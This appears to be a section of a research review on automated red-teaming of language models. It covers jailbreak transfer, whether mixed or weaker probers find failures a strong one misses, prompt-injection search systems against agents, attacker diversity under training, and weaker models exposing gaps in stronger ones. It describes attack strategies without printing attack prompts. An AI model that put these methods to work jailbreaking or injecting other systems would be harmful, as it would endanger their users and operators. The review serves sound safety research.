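Some results show that similarity only partly explains why attacks transfer between models. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, tested attacks developed on four models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, on three other models, all open-weight. The method that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Several methods worked more often on the new targets than on the models used to develop the attacks. If only similarity mattered, an attack should work best on the model it was developed on.

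A likely explanation is that some of the original models were harder to break. A prompt that gets past strong defences may easily get past weak ones, even in an unrelated model. A tester who has to develop attacks on a stand-in might therefore do better with a well-defended model than with a less well-defended one that resembles the target.

Closely related models can also differ in their defences. Kritz and colleagues wrote a conversation that got the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an attacker. The same text worked on 10 of the 12 other models they tried, nearly all of them from OpenAI and Google. One of the two exceptions was the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept going back to refusing.

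Whether an attack transfers also depends on its form. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks written in ordinary text with attacks that feed specially chosen numbers directly into a model's internal processing. Text attacks often transfer between language models, but the numerical ones did not, even between models whose internal lists of numbers had the same length. Two models can group prompts in much the same way and still encode them with different numbers. The similarity score used by Angell and colleagues can still rate such models as similar, because it depends only on which prompts are neighbours.

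Finally, an attacker can learn to produce prompts that are general, working on many models, or specific to the model it trained against. Transluce's attackers generally succeeded more broadly when they had trained against several models. In *Not All Turns Matter*, training an attacker with a penalty for refusals made it more specific. The penalty raised its success rate against the Qwen model it trained against from 88.5% to 92.1%, but cut its success rate against one of OpenAI's open-weight models from 66.2% to 41.4%. Resembling the target probably matters most for specific attacks, because general ones exploit something most models share.

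### An experiment that varies only similarity

None of these studies isolates the effect of similarity on a search. Chang and colleagues held capability roughly constant, but they used a fixed list of prompts instead of a prober. The studies that used probers compared models that also differed in capability. Panfilov and colleagues urge caution about any comparison between model families, because developers use different safety training.

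A better experiment would start with base models of the same size, some from the same pretraining run and others from separate runs or different data. Researchers would turn copies of each into targets with identical safety training, and other copies into probers with identical attack training. Every prober would then attack every target with the same number of queries. Because each model's relatives and strangers would all face one another, the researchers could estimate the success rate for a pair as

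prober's skill + target's weakness + β × similarity of the pair.

A positive β would mean that resemblance helps, and a negative one that difference does. The researchers would need to estimate β under three conditions:

| Where the prober develops its attacks | Who decides whether the target failed | β if resemblance helps carry failures and difference helps notice them |
|---|---|---|
| On its own copy, before one try on the target | A program or answer key | Positive |
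| On the target | A program or answer key | Near zero |
| On the target | The prober, from its own knowledge | Negative |

The last condition would need factual questions, and the researchers would keep an answer key to check the prober's verdicts afterwards. A β well above or below zero in the middle condition would show that similarity also affects how well a prober chooses what to try.

The experiment would need about 1,400 independent test cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 35%. The Google DeepMind tests used 100 scenarios per pair. Chang and colleagues have published their trained models, which could serve as targets, but models with one billion parameters may be too weak to be useful probers. Larger models would take far more computing to train. Another team trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, differing only in their random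 starting values, and each took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

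## Does a mixed group find failures that the strongest prober misses?

A developer who already has a strong prober can spend the rest of the budget on running it again or on a different, weaker prober. The weaker prober will find fewer failures in total, but its value depends on how many it finds that the strong prober missed.

Suppose a target has 100 failures, 60 of type A and 40 of type B. In one run, a strong prober has a 70% chance of finding each type A failure and never finds type B. A weak prober has a 20% chance of finding each type A failure and a 30% chance of finding each type B failure. The strong prober finds 42 failures on average and the weak one 24, so a developer who can do only one run should choose the strong prober.

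A second run changes the answer, because one run of each prober finds more failures than two runs of the strong one. Two independent strong runs both miss a type A failure with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so together they find 91% of the 60, or 54.6. The mixed pair misses a type A failure with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so it finds 45.6 of type A and 12 of type B, or 57.6 in total. But if the target has 80 type A failures and 20 type B failures, two strong runs find 72.8 and the mixed pair finds only 66.8. With these two probers, the mixed pair finds more when over a third of the failures are type B.

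More generally, let sᵢ be the probability that one strong run finds failure i, and wᵢ the probability that one weak run does. After the first strong run, failure i remains undiscovered with probability 1 − sᵢ. Another strong run adds, on average,

the sum, over all failures, of (1 − sᵢ) × sᵢ,

and a weak run adds

the sum, over all failures, of (1 − sᵢ) × wᵢ.

The developer should choose the prober with the larger sum. If the weak prober is less likely to find each failure, its sum is always smaller, however unusual its prompts are. To be worth a run at equal cost, it has to be more likely than the strong prober to find some failures, and there have to be enough of them.

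The advantage of mixing grows with the budget, because each strong run leaves fewer type A failures for the next one. These are the average numbers of new failures from one more run:

| Failures in the target | Strong runs so far | Another strong run adds | A weak run adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 A, 40 B | 1 | 12.6 | 15.6 |
| 60 A, 40 B | 2 | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| 80 A, 20 B | 1 | 16.8 | 10.8 |
| 80 A, 20 B | 2 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

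Even when only 20 failures are of type B, the weak prober is the better choice for the third run. If weak runs cost half as much as strong ones, one strong run and two weak ones would find 74.8 of the failures in the 80–20 case, slightly more than two strong runs would.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page make the best-known general argument for mixed groups in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, each problem solver starts from some solution, uses its own method to find better ones, and stops when the method finds no improvement. In a group, each member starts where the previous one stopped, and the group finishes when no member can improve the solution.

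The theorem assumes that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, and that every other solution can be improved by someone in the pool. It also assumes that exactly one solver has the highest average performance. Hong and Page then draw many solvers at random from the pool, and can draw the same solver many times. They conclude that, for large enough numbers, a randomly chosen group will do better than an equally large group of the best individuals.

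The proof depends on drawing so many solvers that copies of the single best one fill every place in the group of the best. The copies all get stuck at the same solutions, so the group does no better than one of them. A large random group contains every kind of solver, so some member can always improve the current solution until the group reaches the best one. Hong and Page also simulated small groups in which the best solvers were not identical, and the random groups still did slightly better.

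In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised both results. She argued that the theorem needed a further condition to be true, and that the corrected version was trivial. Its assumptions already guarantee that a group containing every kind of solver cannot get stuck, and its group of the best solvers is just copies of one solver. She attributed the simulation results to the random choice of members rather than to diversity, since randomness often helps search algorithms.

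The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain the simulation results, and that the dispute showed a need for clearer measures of diversity. But in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied the simulated problems and found that the random groups' advantage depended on problems so irregular that a solution's value gave little information about the values of nearby solutions. On smoother problems, a method that worked well in one place tended to work well elsewhere, and groups of the best solvers could do better than random groups.

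### Do the assumptions hold for probing?

One of Thompson's objections, that a team of the ablest people never consists of one person repeated, has less force for AI models, because running the strongest prober again does add a copy of it. But a language model writes different prompts each time, so the theorem still exaggerates the problem with copies. In the Google DeepMind tests, for example, Gemini 4 Argon broke many more scenarios against a copy of itself when it had more tries.

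The assumption that someone can always make progress is harder to accept. In probing, it would mean that for every failure the strong prober misses, another prober in the pool can find it. The three Gemini Flash models in the same tests never succeeded against Argon, so including any of them would have added no successes. The assumption is also doubtful for knowledge probing, because models' errors are correlated and every available model may share a false belief.

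Hong and Page's solvers also always recognise an improvement. Probers can do this when a program checks the result, but an unreliable judge may send the next prober in the wrong direction. The theorem guarantees an advantage only for large enough groups and doesn't give a minimum size, so a developer can't use it to choose between two runs and three.

The problem is probably more regular in some parts of a search than in others. *AutoPI* adopts the conjecture that successful prompt injections lie in separate regions, one for each technique, and that small edits rarely lead from one region to another. If so, a strong prober's skill should help it find many failures within a region, but reaching another region might take a different approach. The conjecture is unproven, but it would explain why skill and diversity both seem to help.

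### A test of a group against a single agent

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, directly compared a group with a single prober. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores promising states and returns to them later, to search for prompt injections against a GPT-4o-mini agent with access to files, email and the web. One enhanced search agent found five verified attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler agents, each searching for 60 seconds, together found two attacks of different types.

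The researchers describe a trade-off in which a single optimised agent finds more attacks and a group finds more types of attack. One simple agent searching alone for 180 seconds found nothing, and they conclude that diversity lets weak agents succeed together.

The details don't support that conclusion. One member of the group found both attacks and the other two found none, so the group found no more than that member did. All three agents also started from the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In another of the team's experiments, the number of alerts ranged from 0 to 16 when only the seed changed, and the researchers estimate that 70–90% of alerts are false. With only one seed, the difference between five attacks and two could easily be chance. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the single agent had enhancements that the group's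 members lacked.

Bhatt and colleagues also ran a larger, more informative experiment with up to 100 agents, each with its own seed and 60 seconds to run. About 20 agents found four types of attack. Adding more agents, which were much the same prober, raised the number of attacks to 54 but found no new types. This fits the example with types A and B, but it doesn't show that a different prober would have found a fifth type, because the test environment was small and may have contained few others.

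### Two search strategies with the same model

Stronger evidence comes from groups whose members differ in strategy. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two searchers to find prompt-injection weaknesses in an agent. One looks for new kinds of failure, and the other reworks and extends promising tests. A vulnerability counts as new if it differs from the others in its harmful consequence, its method or where the hostile text enters.

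| Searchers used | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The one that extends promising tests | 45.5% | 24 |
| The one that looks for new failures | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who picked the searcher with the higher success rate would have found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. Adding the narrower searcher to the broader one raised the total by 15. But each searcher proposed up to eight tests per round, so the pair may have run more tests than either did alone. If so, some of the 15 could have come from the extra tests, and a second copy of the broader searcher might have added as many.

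*AutoPI* provides the figures needed to estimate such an overlap. In its experiment, one model with 35 billion parameters attacked 949 scenarios using two strategies. The first started from a known attack and kept reworking it. The second tried each of 132 variants of 34 techniques from a published list, then reworked those that failed. With up to 529 attempts per scenario, the first strategy succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios and used 20 of the 34 techniques. The second succeeded in only 42.9% but used 31 techniques.

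With up to 601 attempts per scenario, the first strategy succeeded in 68.2% of scenarios. Adding the sweep's results raised the total to 70.6%. The sweep succeeded in about 406 scenarios, but the first strategy had missed only about 23 of them. The first strategy's last 72 attempts per scenario added about 11 scenarios with far fewer queries than the sweep. A developer trying to break as many scenarios as possible would therefore have got more for their money by running the stronger strategy longer, at least up to that point.

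The answer changes if a failure means a technique that works against the target. The first strategy had used all 20 of its techniques by the 100th attempt, and the next 501 attempts added none. The sweep raised the total to 32. A developer who wants to train the target against many kinds of attack would gain much more from the sweep, even though it broke fewer scenarios.

Three rival attack programs also covered more techniques together than any one did alone. Their successful attacks used 22, 21 and 21 of the 34 techniques individually, and 28 combined. On a second benchmark of 41 scenarios, the sweep succeeded in 14, while two of these rivals succeeded in 16 and 15. Although the sweep succeeded slightly less often, it broke two scenarios that neither rival had broken. The results don't show whether another run of the best rival would have broken those two as well.

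Another comparison suggests that even a capable general attacker misses many failures. *AutoPI* cites Google DeepMind figures showing that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the limit was 150 attempts, but withstood an attacker limited to one technique in only 36%. In at least 24% of all scenarios, the restricted attacker must therefore have succeeded where the general one failed in these tests. This supports dividing a search by technique, which a developer can do by giving different instructions to copies of its strongest prober. It is much weaker evidence for adding a less capable model.

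### Where weaker attackers did better

ASPIRE also allows a comparison between attacking models. When the target was an agent that plans and acts in a single loop, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest success rate of four attackers in banking, travel and Slack, the workplace chat program. Other models had the highest rates in the remaining four task groups:

| Task group | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Best of the other three attackers |
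|---|---|---|
| Banking | 75.3% | 33.3% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| Travel | 52.1% | 18.3% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) |
| Slack | 46.8% | 41.0% (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Office work | 35.4% | 39.2% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| Daily life | 32.6% | 40.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) |
| GitHub | 40.9% | 44.4% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) |
| Shopping | 39.7% | 41.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) |

The weaker models' apparent advantages on some failures, which would make a mixed group worthwhile if real, may have been due to chance. A run contained at most 128 tests, so a measured rate of 40% could easily be off by eight points in either direction, and the weaker models' leads were no larger than that. When He and colleagues repeated the tests on an agent with separate planning and acting stages, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest rate in all seven groups.

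### How training for success narrows a prober

Training can make a strong prober repetitive, which increases the value of adding a different one. Suppose a prober uses one method in half of its attacks, where it succeeds 40% of the time, and another method in the other half, where it succeeds 20% of the time. As a simplification, suppose each round of training multiplies each method's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The first method's share rises to 67% after one round and 97% after five. Over those five rounds, the prober's overall success rate rises from 30% to about 39%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would see steady improvement. But the prober has almost stopped using the second method and is likely to miss failures that only that method can expose.

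*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* measured this effect in three training runs, following up a loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. Chris Tava of Microsoft trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller target, while also training the target to resist it. At each check, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava calculated the average distance in meaning between attacks for the same request.

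The spread fell to the 61–63% mentioned earlier, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Part of the drop in spread occurred because attacks got longer, and longer attacks tend to look more alike under this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, 68–72% of the original spread remained. Late in training, one family of attacks accounted for 63% of successes, although it had produced none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes.

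In two of the three runs, the attacks became more varied, by up to 66%, before they narrowed. A developer could therefore keep copies of the attacker from several stages of training and use them as a group. It is unknown whether the earlier copies would find failures that the final one misses.

An attacker can also find more failures while varying its wording less. Before training, the attacker succeeded on four to six of the 26 requests when it had eight attempts at each. After training, its wording was less varied, but it succeeded on all 26. It may have lost the ability to show how many different ways the target model can fail on each request.

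That loss matters when developers use the attacks to train a more robust model. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which researchers expanded a model's safety training with attacks that clustered around two templates. The model's failure rate on an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Are smaller models more varied?

Some evidence suggests that smaller models naturally repeat themselves less than larger ones. In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a riddle or the name of an African capital. Each model answered every prompt ten times. A classifier counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a reworded joke didn't count as new.

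On average, Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74 different answers in ten tries, and Llama 3.1 405B gave 3.20. Among the Gemma 2 models, the number fell from 5.66 for the 2B model to 3.03 for the 27B. But GPT-4o was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini, and Llama 405B was more varied than Llama 70B. The classifier agreed with human labels only 79% of the time, though the gap between the smallest and largest Llama models is probably too big for its errors to explain.

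Variety alone doesn't make a good prober. When Zhang and colleagues also scored the answers for quality and variety together, Llama 3.1 405B beat Llama 3.2 1B by 3.39 to 2.81 out of 10. Much of the small Llama's variety evidently came from poor answers. The small Gemma model still led the largest Gemma, by 4.63 to 3.77. All of these models are now old, and none of the prompts asked a model to look for failures.

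In attacks, the smaller model can be the narrower one. He and colleagues measured how evenly each attacker's successes were spread over different consequences, using normalised entropy:

−(the sum, over all K kinds, of pₖ × ln pₖ) / ln K,

where pₖ is the share of successes of kind k. The score is 1 if all kinds are equally common and 0 if every success is of one kind. If there are four kinds, and one accounts for 85% of successes and the others for 5% each, it is 0.42. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.903 and the lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only 0.593. Their scores for variety of method were almost equal, at 0.775 and 0.768.

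The two studies are compatible, because NoveltyBench counts everything a model writes and ASPIRE counts only attacks that work. A small model might try many things and succeed only at the easy ones. A difficult consequence can require the target to complete several steps in order, and a more capable attacker is better at arranging that. Variety among successful attacks is what matters for a mixed group, and the limited evidence on it favours the more capable model.

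### Rewarding variety

A developer can also try to make its strong prober more varied. The simplest way is to show the model its earlier answers and ask for something different, which Zhang and colleagues found could increase variety. Another way is to change the training. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many targets, and Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks in a new style.

Another approach is to define the kinds of attack in advance and search for one of each. *Rainbow Teaming* (Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other, and searches for a successful attack to fill each cell. A second success in a filled cell adds no coverage, so there is a reason to try other cells. AutoPI's sweep is similar, but it works through a list of techniques instead of a grid.

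Rewards based on numerical distance are easier to exploit. *AutoPI* reports that attackers trained with them have changed capital letters or added irrelevant opening words to look more original. A fixed list of techniques avoids this problem because such edits don't change the technique. But a list leaves out techniques that nobody has thought of, and it favors any attacker that uses the same list to search. *AutoPI* therefore also compared attacks by numerical distance. The sweep led on scenarios that the known attack hadn't already broken, but over all scenarios a rival matched it on one version of the measure and beat it on another.

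These methods can give a strong prober some of the variety it lacks, which weakens the case for adding a weaker model but doesn't remove it. A model instructed to try every technique may still be bad at some of them, or may never generate a question that a model with different training would readily produce.

### What a developer would need to measure

Researchers could settle the dispute by counting the new failures each added prober finds, and comparing that with how many more the strongest prober would find if the same money were spent on extra runs of it. They usually report each prober's success rate or a score for its variety, but neither measures how many failures two probers have in common. In the Google DeepMind tests, for example, Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash in 69% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against it in 30%. Depending on the overlap, the two together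 could have succeeded in anywhere from 69% to 99% of scenarios.

Accounting for cost can reverse a ranking of attackers by success rate. On one of ASPIRE's two benchmarks, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Luna, but each confirmed vulnerability cost $0.51 with Gemini and $0.23 with Luna. On the other benchmark, each cost $2.00 with Gemini and $0.68 with Luna. The less successful attacker might therefore find more vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. But these are average costs, and the next vulnerability usually costs more than the last, so the relevant figure is the cost of finding one that the developer hasn't already found.

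To measure this, researchers could run each prober several times on the same scenarios and record which ones it breaks in each run. They could then estimate sᵢ and wᵢ for every scenario and calculate what any mixture should find for a given budget. Several runs are essential because Bhatt and colleagues found that the seed alone could change the result completely. In an open-ended search, researchers would also need to agree in advance when two failures count as the same, because AutoPI's results show that counting techniques instead of scenarios can reverse the conclusion.

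A developer can test this without waiting for such a study by giving the weaker prober a small budget and only the scenarios that the strong prober has failed to break. If $100 spent this way exposes five new failures, and the last $100 spent on the strong prober exposed two, the next $100 should go to the weaker prober.

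## Can a weaker model find gaps in a stronger model's knowledge?

In the Google DeepMind tests, a short program could check whether an attack had worked, however capable the target was. But when the failure is a wrong answer, someone has to know the right answer to detect it. A weaker model can easily ask a question that a stronger model gets wrong, but may be unable to show that the answer is wrong.

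The prober can sometimes check replies to a question it couldn't answer itself by starting from the answer. Suppose a small model with access to a computer multiplies two 30-digit prime numbers and asks a stronger model, which has no computer, to find them. The stronger model will almost certainly fail, and the small model can check the reply with one multiplication, though it could never have factored the product itself. If the small model instead asks how a rare drug affects the liver, the stronger model may also get this wrong, but the small model has nothing to check the reply against.

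In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model invents tasks and judges how well another model, or a copy of itself, performs them. The paper points out that recognising a correct solution is often easier than producing one. This is true of factoring and many puzzles, but much less true of facts. For example, judging whether a lighthouse lamp was first lit in 1871 takes much the same knowledge as recalling the date.

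Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, go further and argue that a model working alone can't write questions beyond its own ability, and so can't test a stronger model. The factoring example shows that a model can write such questions, but the argument does hold when the prober has to work out the answer key for itself.

AutoBencher gives the prober information that the target doesn't get, such as Wikipedia articles for history questions and Python libraries for mathematics. ChatGPT correctly answered more than 97% of the questions in an earlier benchmark that a model had written from memory, but only about 60% of AutoBencher's. Outside information explains only part of this drop, because AutoBencher also uses the target's past scores to choose harder topics. With this feedback, the best model's error rate rose from 26% to 44% on history questions and from 14% to 48% on science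 questions.

### Stochastic error ascent

Song and colleagues' method for finding factual errors, stochastic error ascent, searches English Wikipedia, which they divided into 28.8 million paragraphs. The search starts with 40 paragraphs from 13 subject categories, and GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph. If the target model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the program marks the paragraph as a source error. It then finds articles whose summaries resemble the source errors, collects the most similar paragraphs from those articles, and draws 40 at random for the next round.

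The program also records which paragraphs each source error led to, and it stops using a source error if the target's average error rate on those paragraphs is below 50%. For example, a target might fail on a paragraph about one painter's exhibitions but do well on most similar paragraphs, so searching further there would waste queries. After 20 rounds, the target has answered 20,000 questions, which cost about $30 to write.

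When Song and colleagues had the program choose paragraphs at random, the target's overall error rate barely rose from round to round. Choosing by similarity therefore matters a great deal. A separate text-comparison model makes those choices, so the prober doesn't have to identify where the target is weak.

On the same budget, stochastic error ascent found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery. But the counts aren't directly comparable, because the first is of source errors and the second is of failed tasks. Song and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to Automated Capability Discovery's reliance on what a model already knows. The comparison with AutoBencher is fairer, since both methods used Wikipedia and asked the same number of questions. The targets' average error rate was 38% with stochastic error ascent and 30% with AutoBencher, a relative difference of 26.7%.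 GPT-4o wrote the questions for all three methods, so differences in the prober's capability can't explain these results.

GPT-4o was also one of the eight targets and got at least 1,000 of its own questions wrong, so the paragraphs let it expose gaps in its own knowledge. It also found errors in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, since better reasoning seldom helps a target with a date it never learned. Outside facts therefore reduce the need for a capable prober. But the study didn't try a weaker prober, so it doesn't show how small one could be before its questions became unclear.

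One result raises doubts about whether some of the errors reflect gaps in knowledge. Song and colleagues took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and asked them again with the source text attached. GPT-4o got only 28.6% right, which they interpret as the model relying on its memory over the text. But guessing among four options would give 25%, and GPT-4o had written the answer keys from the same text. The five students found every key they checked correct, but they were checking that the answer was in the paragraph, and another option might also have been defensible. They also checked a random sample of all the questions, and flawed questions would be more common among those GPT-4o got wrong.

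### False failures and stronger targets

Flawed questions are a greater problem when the target is strong. Suppose a share e of the answer keys is wrong, and the target independently gets a share t of the questions wrong. If the target's wrong answers never happen to match a wrong key, the share of apparent failures in which the target was actually right is

e(1 − t) / (e(1 − t) + t).

Human checkers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's questions. At that rate, 7% of apparent failures are false if the target model's error rate is 40%, 31% if it is 10%, and 71% if it is 2%. A prober that works well on today's models could therefore produce mostly false failures on a much better one.

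Answer keys are also harder to get right when a question requires several steps. In *SAGE* (2026), one model writes questions for a search agent to answer by finding and combining documents. When the agent's answer differed from the question-writer's, the question-writer had made a mistake in about 20% of cases, and the question was ambiguous in another 7%.

A prober can reduce such mistakes by checking its answers before it uses them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, let the prober search the web and run Python code to establish each answer. Their program also divides its effort between new topics and variations on earlier questions. When it chooses which earlier question to build on, it gives each one a score of

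failure rate + β × √(ln N / n),

where the failure rate is the share of new questions derived from it that the target got wrong, n is the number of those new questions, N is the number derived from the whole branch, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term favours questions the program has seldom built on. With N = 100 and β = 0.2, a question that has led to six failures in ten tries scores 0.74, while one that has led to one failure in two tries scores 0.80, so the program builds on the second.

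Between 71% and 90% of ProbeLLM's questions exposed an error in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on which of five benchmarks supplied the starting questions. For AutoDetect, an earlier method, the range was 38% to 67%. But GPT-5.2, which is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the questions for both methods, so this comparison provides no evidence about whether a weaker model can find gaps in a stronger one's knowledge.

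Outside checks are useful for verifying attack results as well as facts. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) compared a judge model's verdicts on attacks against AI agents with what the agents actually did in a test environment. For one class of attack, the success rate based on the judge's verdicts differed from the rate based on the agents' actions by 73 to 100 percentage points.

### Using shared failures to decide where to look

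Models often share mistakes, so a tester with an answer key can use one model's errors to decide where to test another. Song and colleagues found that errors by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini overlapped heavily, mostly in culture and the arts. Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output shared errors in health and natural science. Every search for errors started from the same paragraphs, so some of the overlap may come from the method.

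The overlap also depended on which model the program had searched. GPT-4o mini's results had a correlation of 0.917 with GPT-4o's on questions chosen for GPT-4o's failures, but only 0.423 on questions chosen for GPT-4o mini's failures.

Saban used shared failures to predict where a model would fail before testing it. Saban grouped 1,253 difficult tasks mainly by which of 18 models had failed on them, then left out one model at a time and used the most similar remaining model to predict which groups the omitted model would mostly fail. These predictions scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But Saban notes that earlier research found such predictions less reliable for models stronger than those already tested, which is the case most relevant here.

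### Writing questions that separate two models

Documents are less useful for testing reasoning, because no paragraph in them contains the answer to a new mathematics problem. *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can write such problems. The prober, called the asker, is given two other models, the solvers, and has to write a mathematics question that exactly one of them answers correctly. Before writing this final question, it can ask four practice questions and see summaries of the solvers' answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solves the final question three times to establish the answer, and the question is disqualified if the three answers differ.

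There were 20 solvers, which make 190 pairs, and each asker faced every pair ten times:

| Asker | Questions that exactly one solver got right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no practice questions | 16.3% |

Some of these successes could be luck. If two equally good solvers each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, exactly one will do so half the time. However, the solver with the worse overall record gave the correct answer in only 75 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 853 successful sessions, so most of Gemini's questions reflected a real difference between the solvers. The 75 exceptions may include gaps in a stronger model that a weaker model doesn't have.

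Pratt and colleagues argue that a model must be more capable than the solvers to write such questions consistently, because judging a problem's difficulty requires understanding how to solve it. Success generally rose with the asker's ability, although there were only five askers. Weaker askers mostly failed by writing questions that both solvers could answer. The frontier models wrote harder questions for a hard pair of solvers than for an easy pair, while the less capable models wrote questions of about the same difficulty for both.

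These results show that ability helps, but the rules don't require the asker to be more capable than the solvers. The asker never has to solve its own question, because Gemini 3.1 Pro supplies the answer. It may also reuse a practice question. A weak asker could therefore try practice questions until the two solvers disagreed, then ask the same question again without knowing which solver was right. In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the asker, used a more sophisticated version of this strategy. After one solver miscounted the letter sequences that avoid a certain pattern, Gemini posed a similar counting problem, and the same solver failed again.

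Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell by 28.6 points when it had no practice questions through which to observe the solvers. This put it well below Qwen3.5-4B, a small and far less capable model that did have practice questions. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the test without practice used only 50 questions, each given to all 190 pairs.

Pratt and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to write such questions, using solvers that were no better at mathematics than it was. After this training, its average score rose by about one to three points on three mathematics benchmarks and fell by 0.7 points on a fourth. This suggests that writing and answering questions use some of the same skills. It is weak evidence that a model has to be more capable than the solvers it writes questions for.

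Ask-E would also be difficult to use on the most capable model available, because it needs a model that can reliably solve the final question. It counts a question only if one of the solvers gets it right, so it can't reveal a mistake that both make. A weaker asker can find a question on which the strongest model disagrees with others, but someone still has to find out which model is right.

### Larger questioners and more varied questions

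*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful comparison of prober size with training. A prober with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters writes questions about 1,000 photographs for the target to answer. A larger model checks whether each question is valid and whether the target's answer is correct.

The team trained each questioner in two ways. In expert iteration, the questioner repeatedly trains on those of its own questions that exposed a failure. The alternative was reinforcement learning with extra rewards for variety. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of valid questions that each target got wrong, and the last shows how many visual skills the questions tested, averaged over the three targets:

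| Questioner | 3-billion target | 7-billion target | 8-billion target | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, expert iteration | 38.4 | 28.7 | 23.7 | 102 |
| 7 billion, expert iteration | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.8 | 104 |
| 3 billion, reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 44.6 | 29.4 | 115 |
| 7 billion, reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 54.3 | 39.0 | 107 |

The smaller questioner trained with reinforcement learning exposed failures more often than the larger one trained with expert iteration, against every target. Averaged over the targets, using the larger questioner instead of the smaller one raised the failure rate by 2.7 points with expert iteration and 7.7 points with reinforcement learning. Switching from expert iteration to reinforcement learning raised it by 10.2 points for the smaller questioner and 15.2 points for the larger. The training method therefore mattered more than size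 over this range, though the larger questioner gained more from reinforcement learning.

It would be easy to credit the variety rewards for the success of reinforcement learning, since its questions were also much more varied. But when Jain and colleagues removed those rewards, the failure rate rose. These are the results for the smaller questioner against the 3-billion-parameter target:

| What the training rewarded | Failure rate | Skills tested |
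|---|---|---|
| Valid questions that the target got wrong | 66.7% | 108 |
| The same, plus variety of meaning | 56.5% | 118 |
| The same, plus variety of meaning and of opening words | 47.6% | 126 |

The full variety reward increased the number of skills tested by 18 and lowered the failure rate by 19 points. With reinforcement learning, the larger questioner raised the average failure rate by almost eight points but tested eight fewer skills. A larger questioner without variety rewards would therefore suit a developer who wants as many wrong answers as possible, while variety would be more useful for mapping the target's weaknesses. The skill count includes skills that the target handled well, though, so some of the 18 added skills may not be weaknesses.

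A larger questioner can also find more failures in the same skill. The 8-billion-parameter target failed 23.5% of the smaller questioner's questions about reading computer interfaces and 50.0% of the larger questioner's. A developer who used only the smaller questioner might have concluded that this weakness largely disappears in more capable models.

All of these models are small. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the target had failed for the final scores, and human reviewers agreed with 75% of its verdicts. The questioners also trained on feedback from a 30-billion-parameter judge, which is larger than any of the targets. The study shows that a small model can be trained to generate hard questions for a larger one, but it relied on a more capable model to determine which answers were wrong.

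### What outside evidence can replace

To find factual gaps in a stronger model's knowledge, a weaker model only needs to be able to read a document that contains the answer and write a clear question about it. A record of past errors can show it where to look. Finding reasoning failures takes more capability, because a weak model tends to write problems that are too easy. Practice against the stronger model helps, but each problem still needs a correct answer. In mathematics and coding, a program can often provide one. Without a program or a reliable source, a judge has to work out the answer, and it should be unlikely to share the stronger model's mistake.

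No study has measured how much outside evidence helps a weaker prober catch up with a more capable one. To find out, researchers could give small, medium-sized and frontier probers the same target and the same number of questions. Each prober would work once from memory, once with a source paragraph, and once with both the paragraph and a record of the target's earlier errors. Experts would check every apparent failure against the source, and the researchers would count only the failures they confirm. The researchers could repeat the experiment in mathematics, with a program in place of the paragraph.

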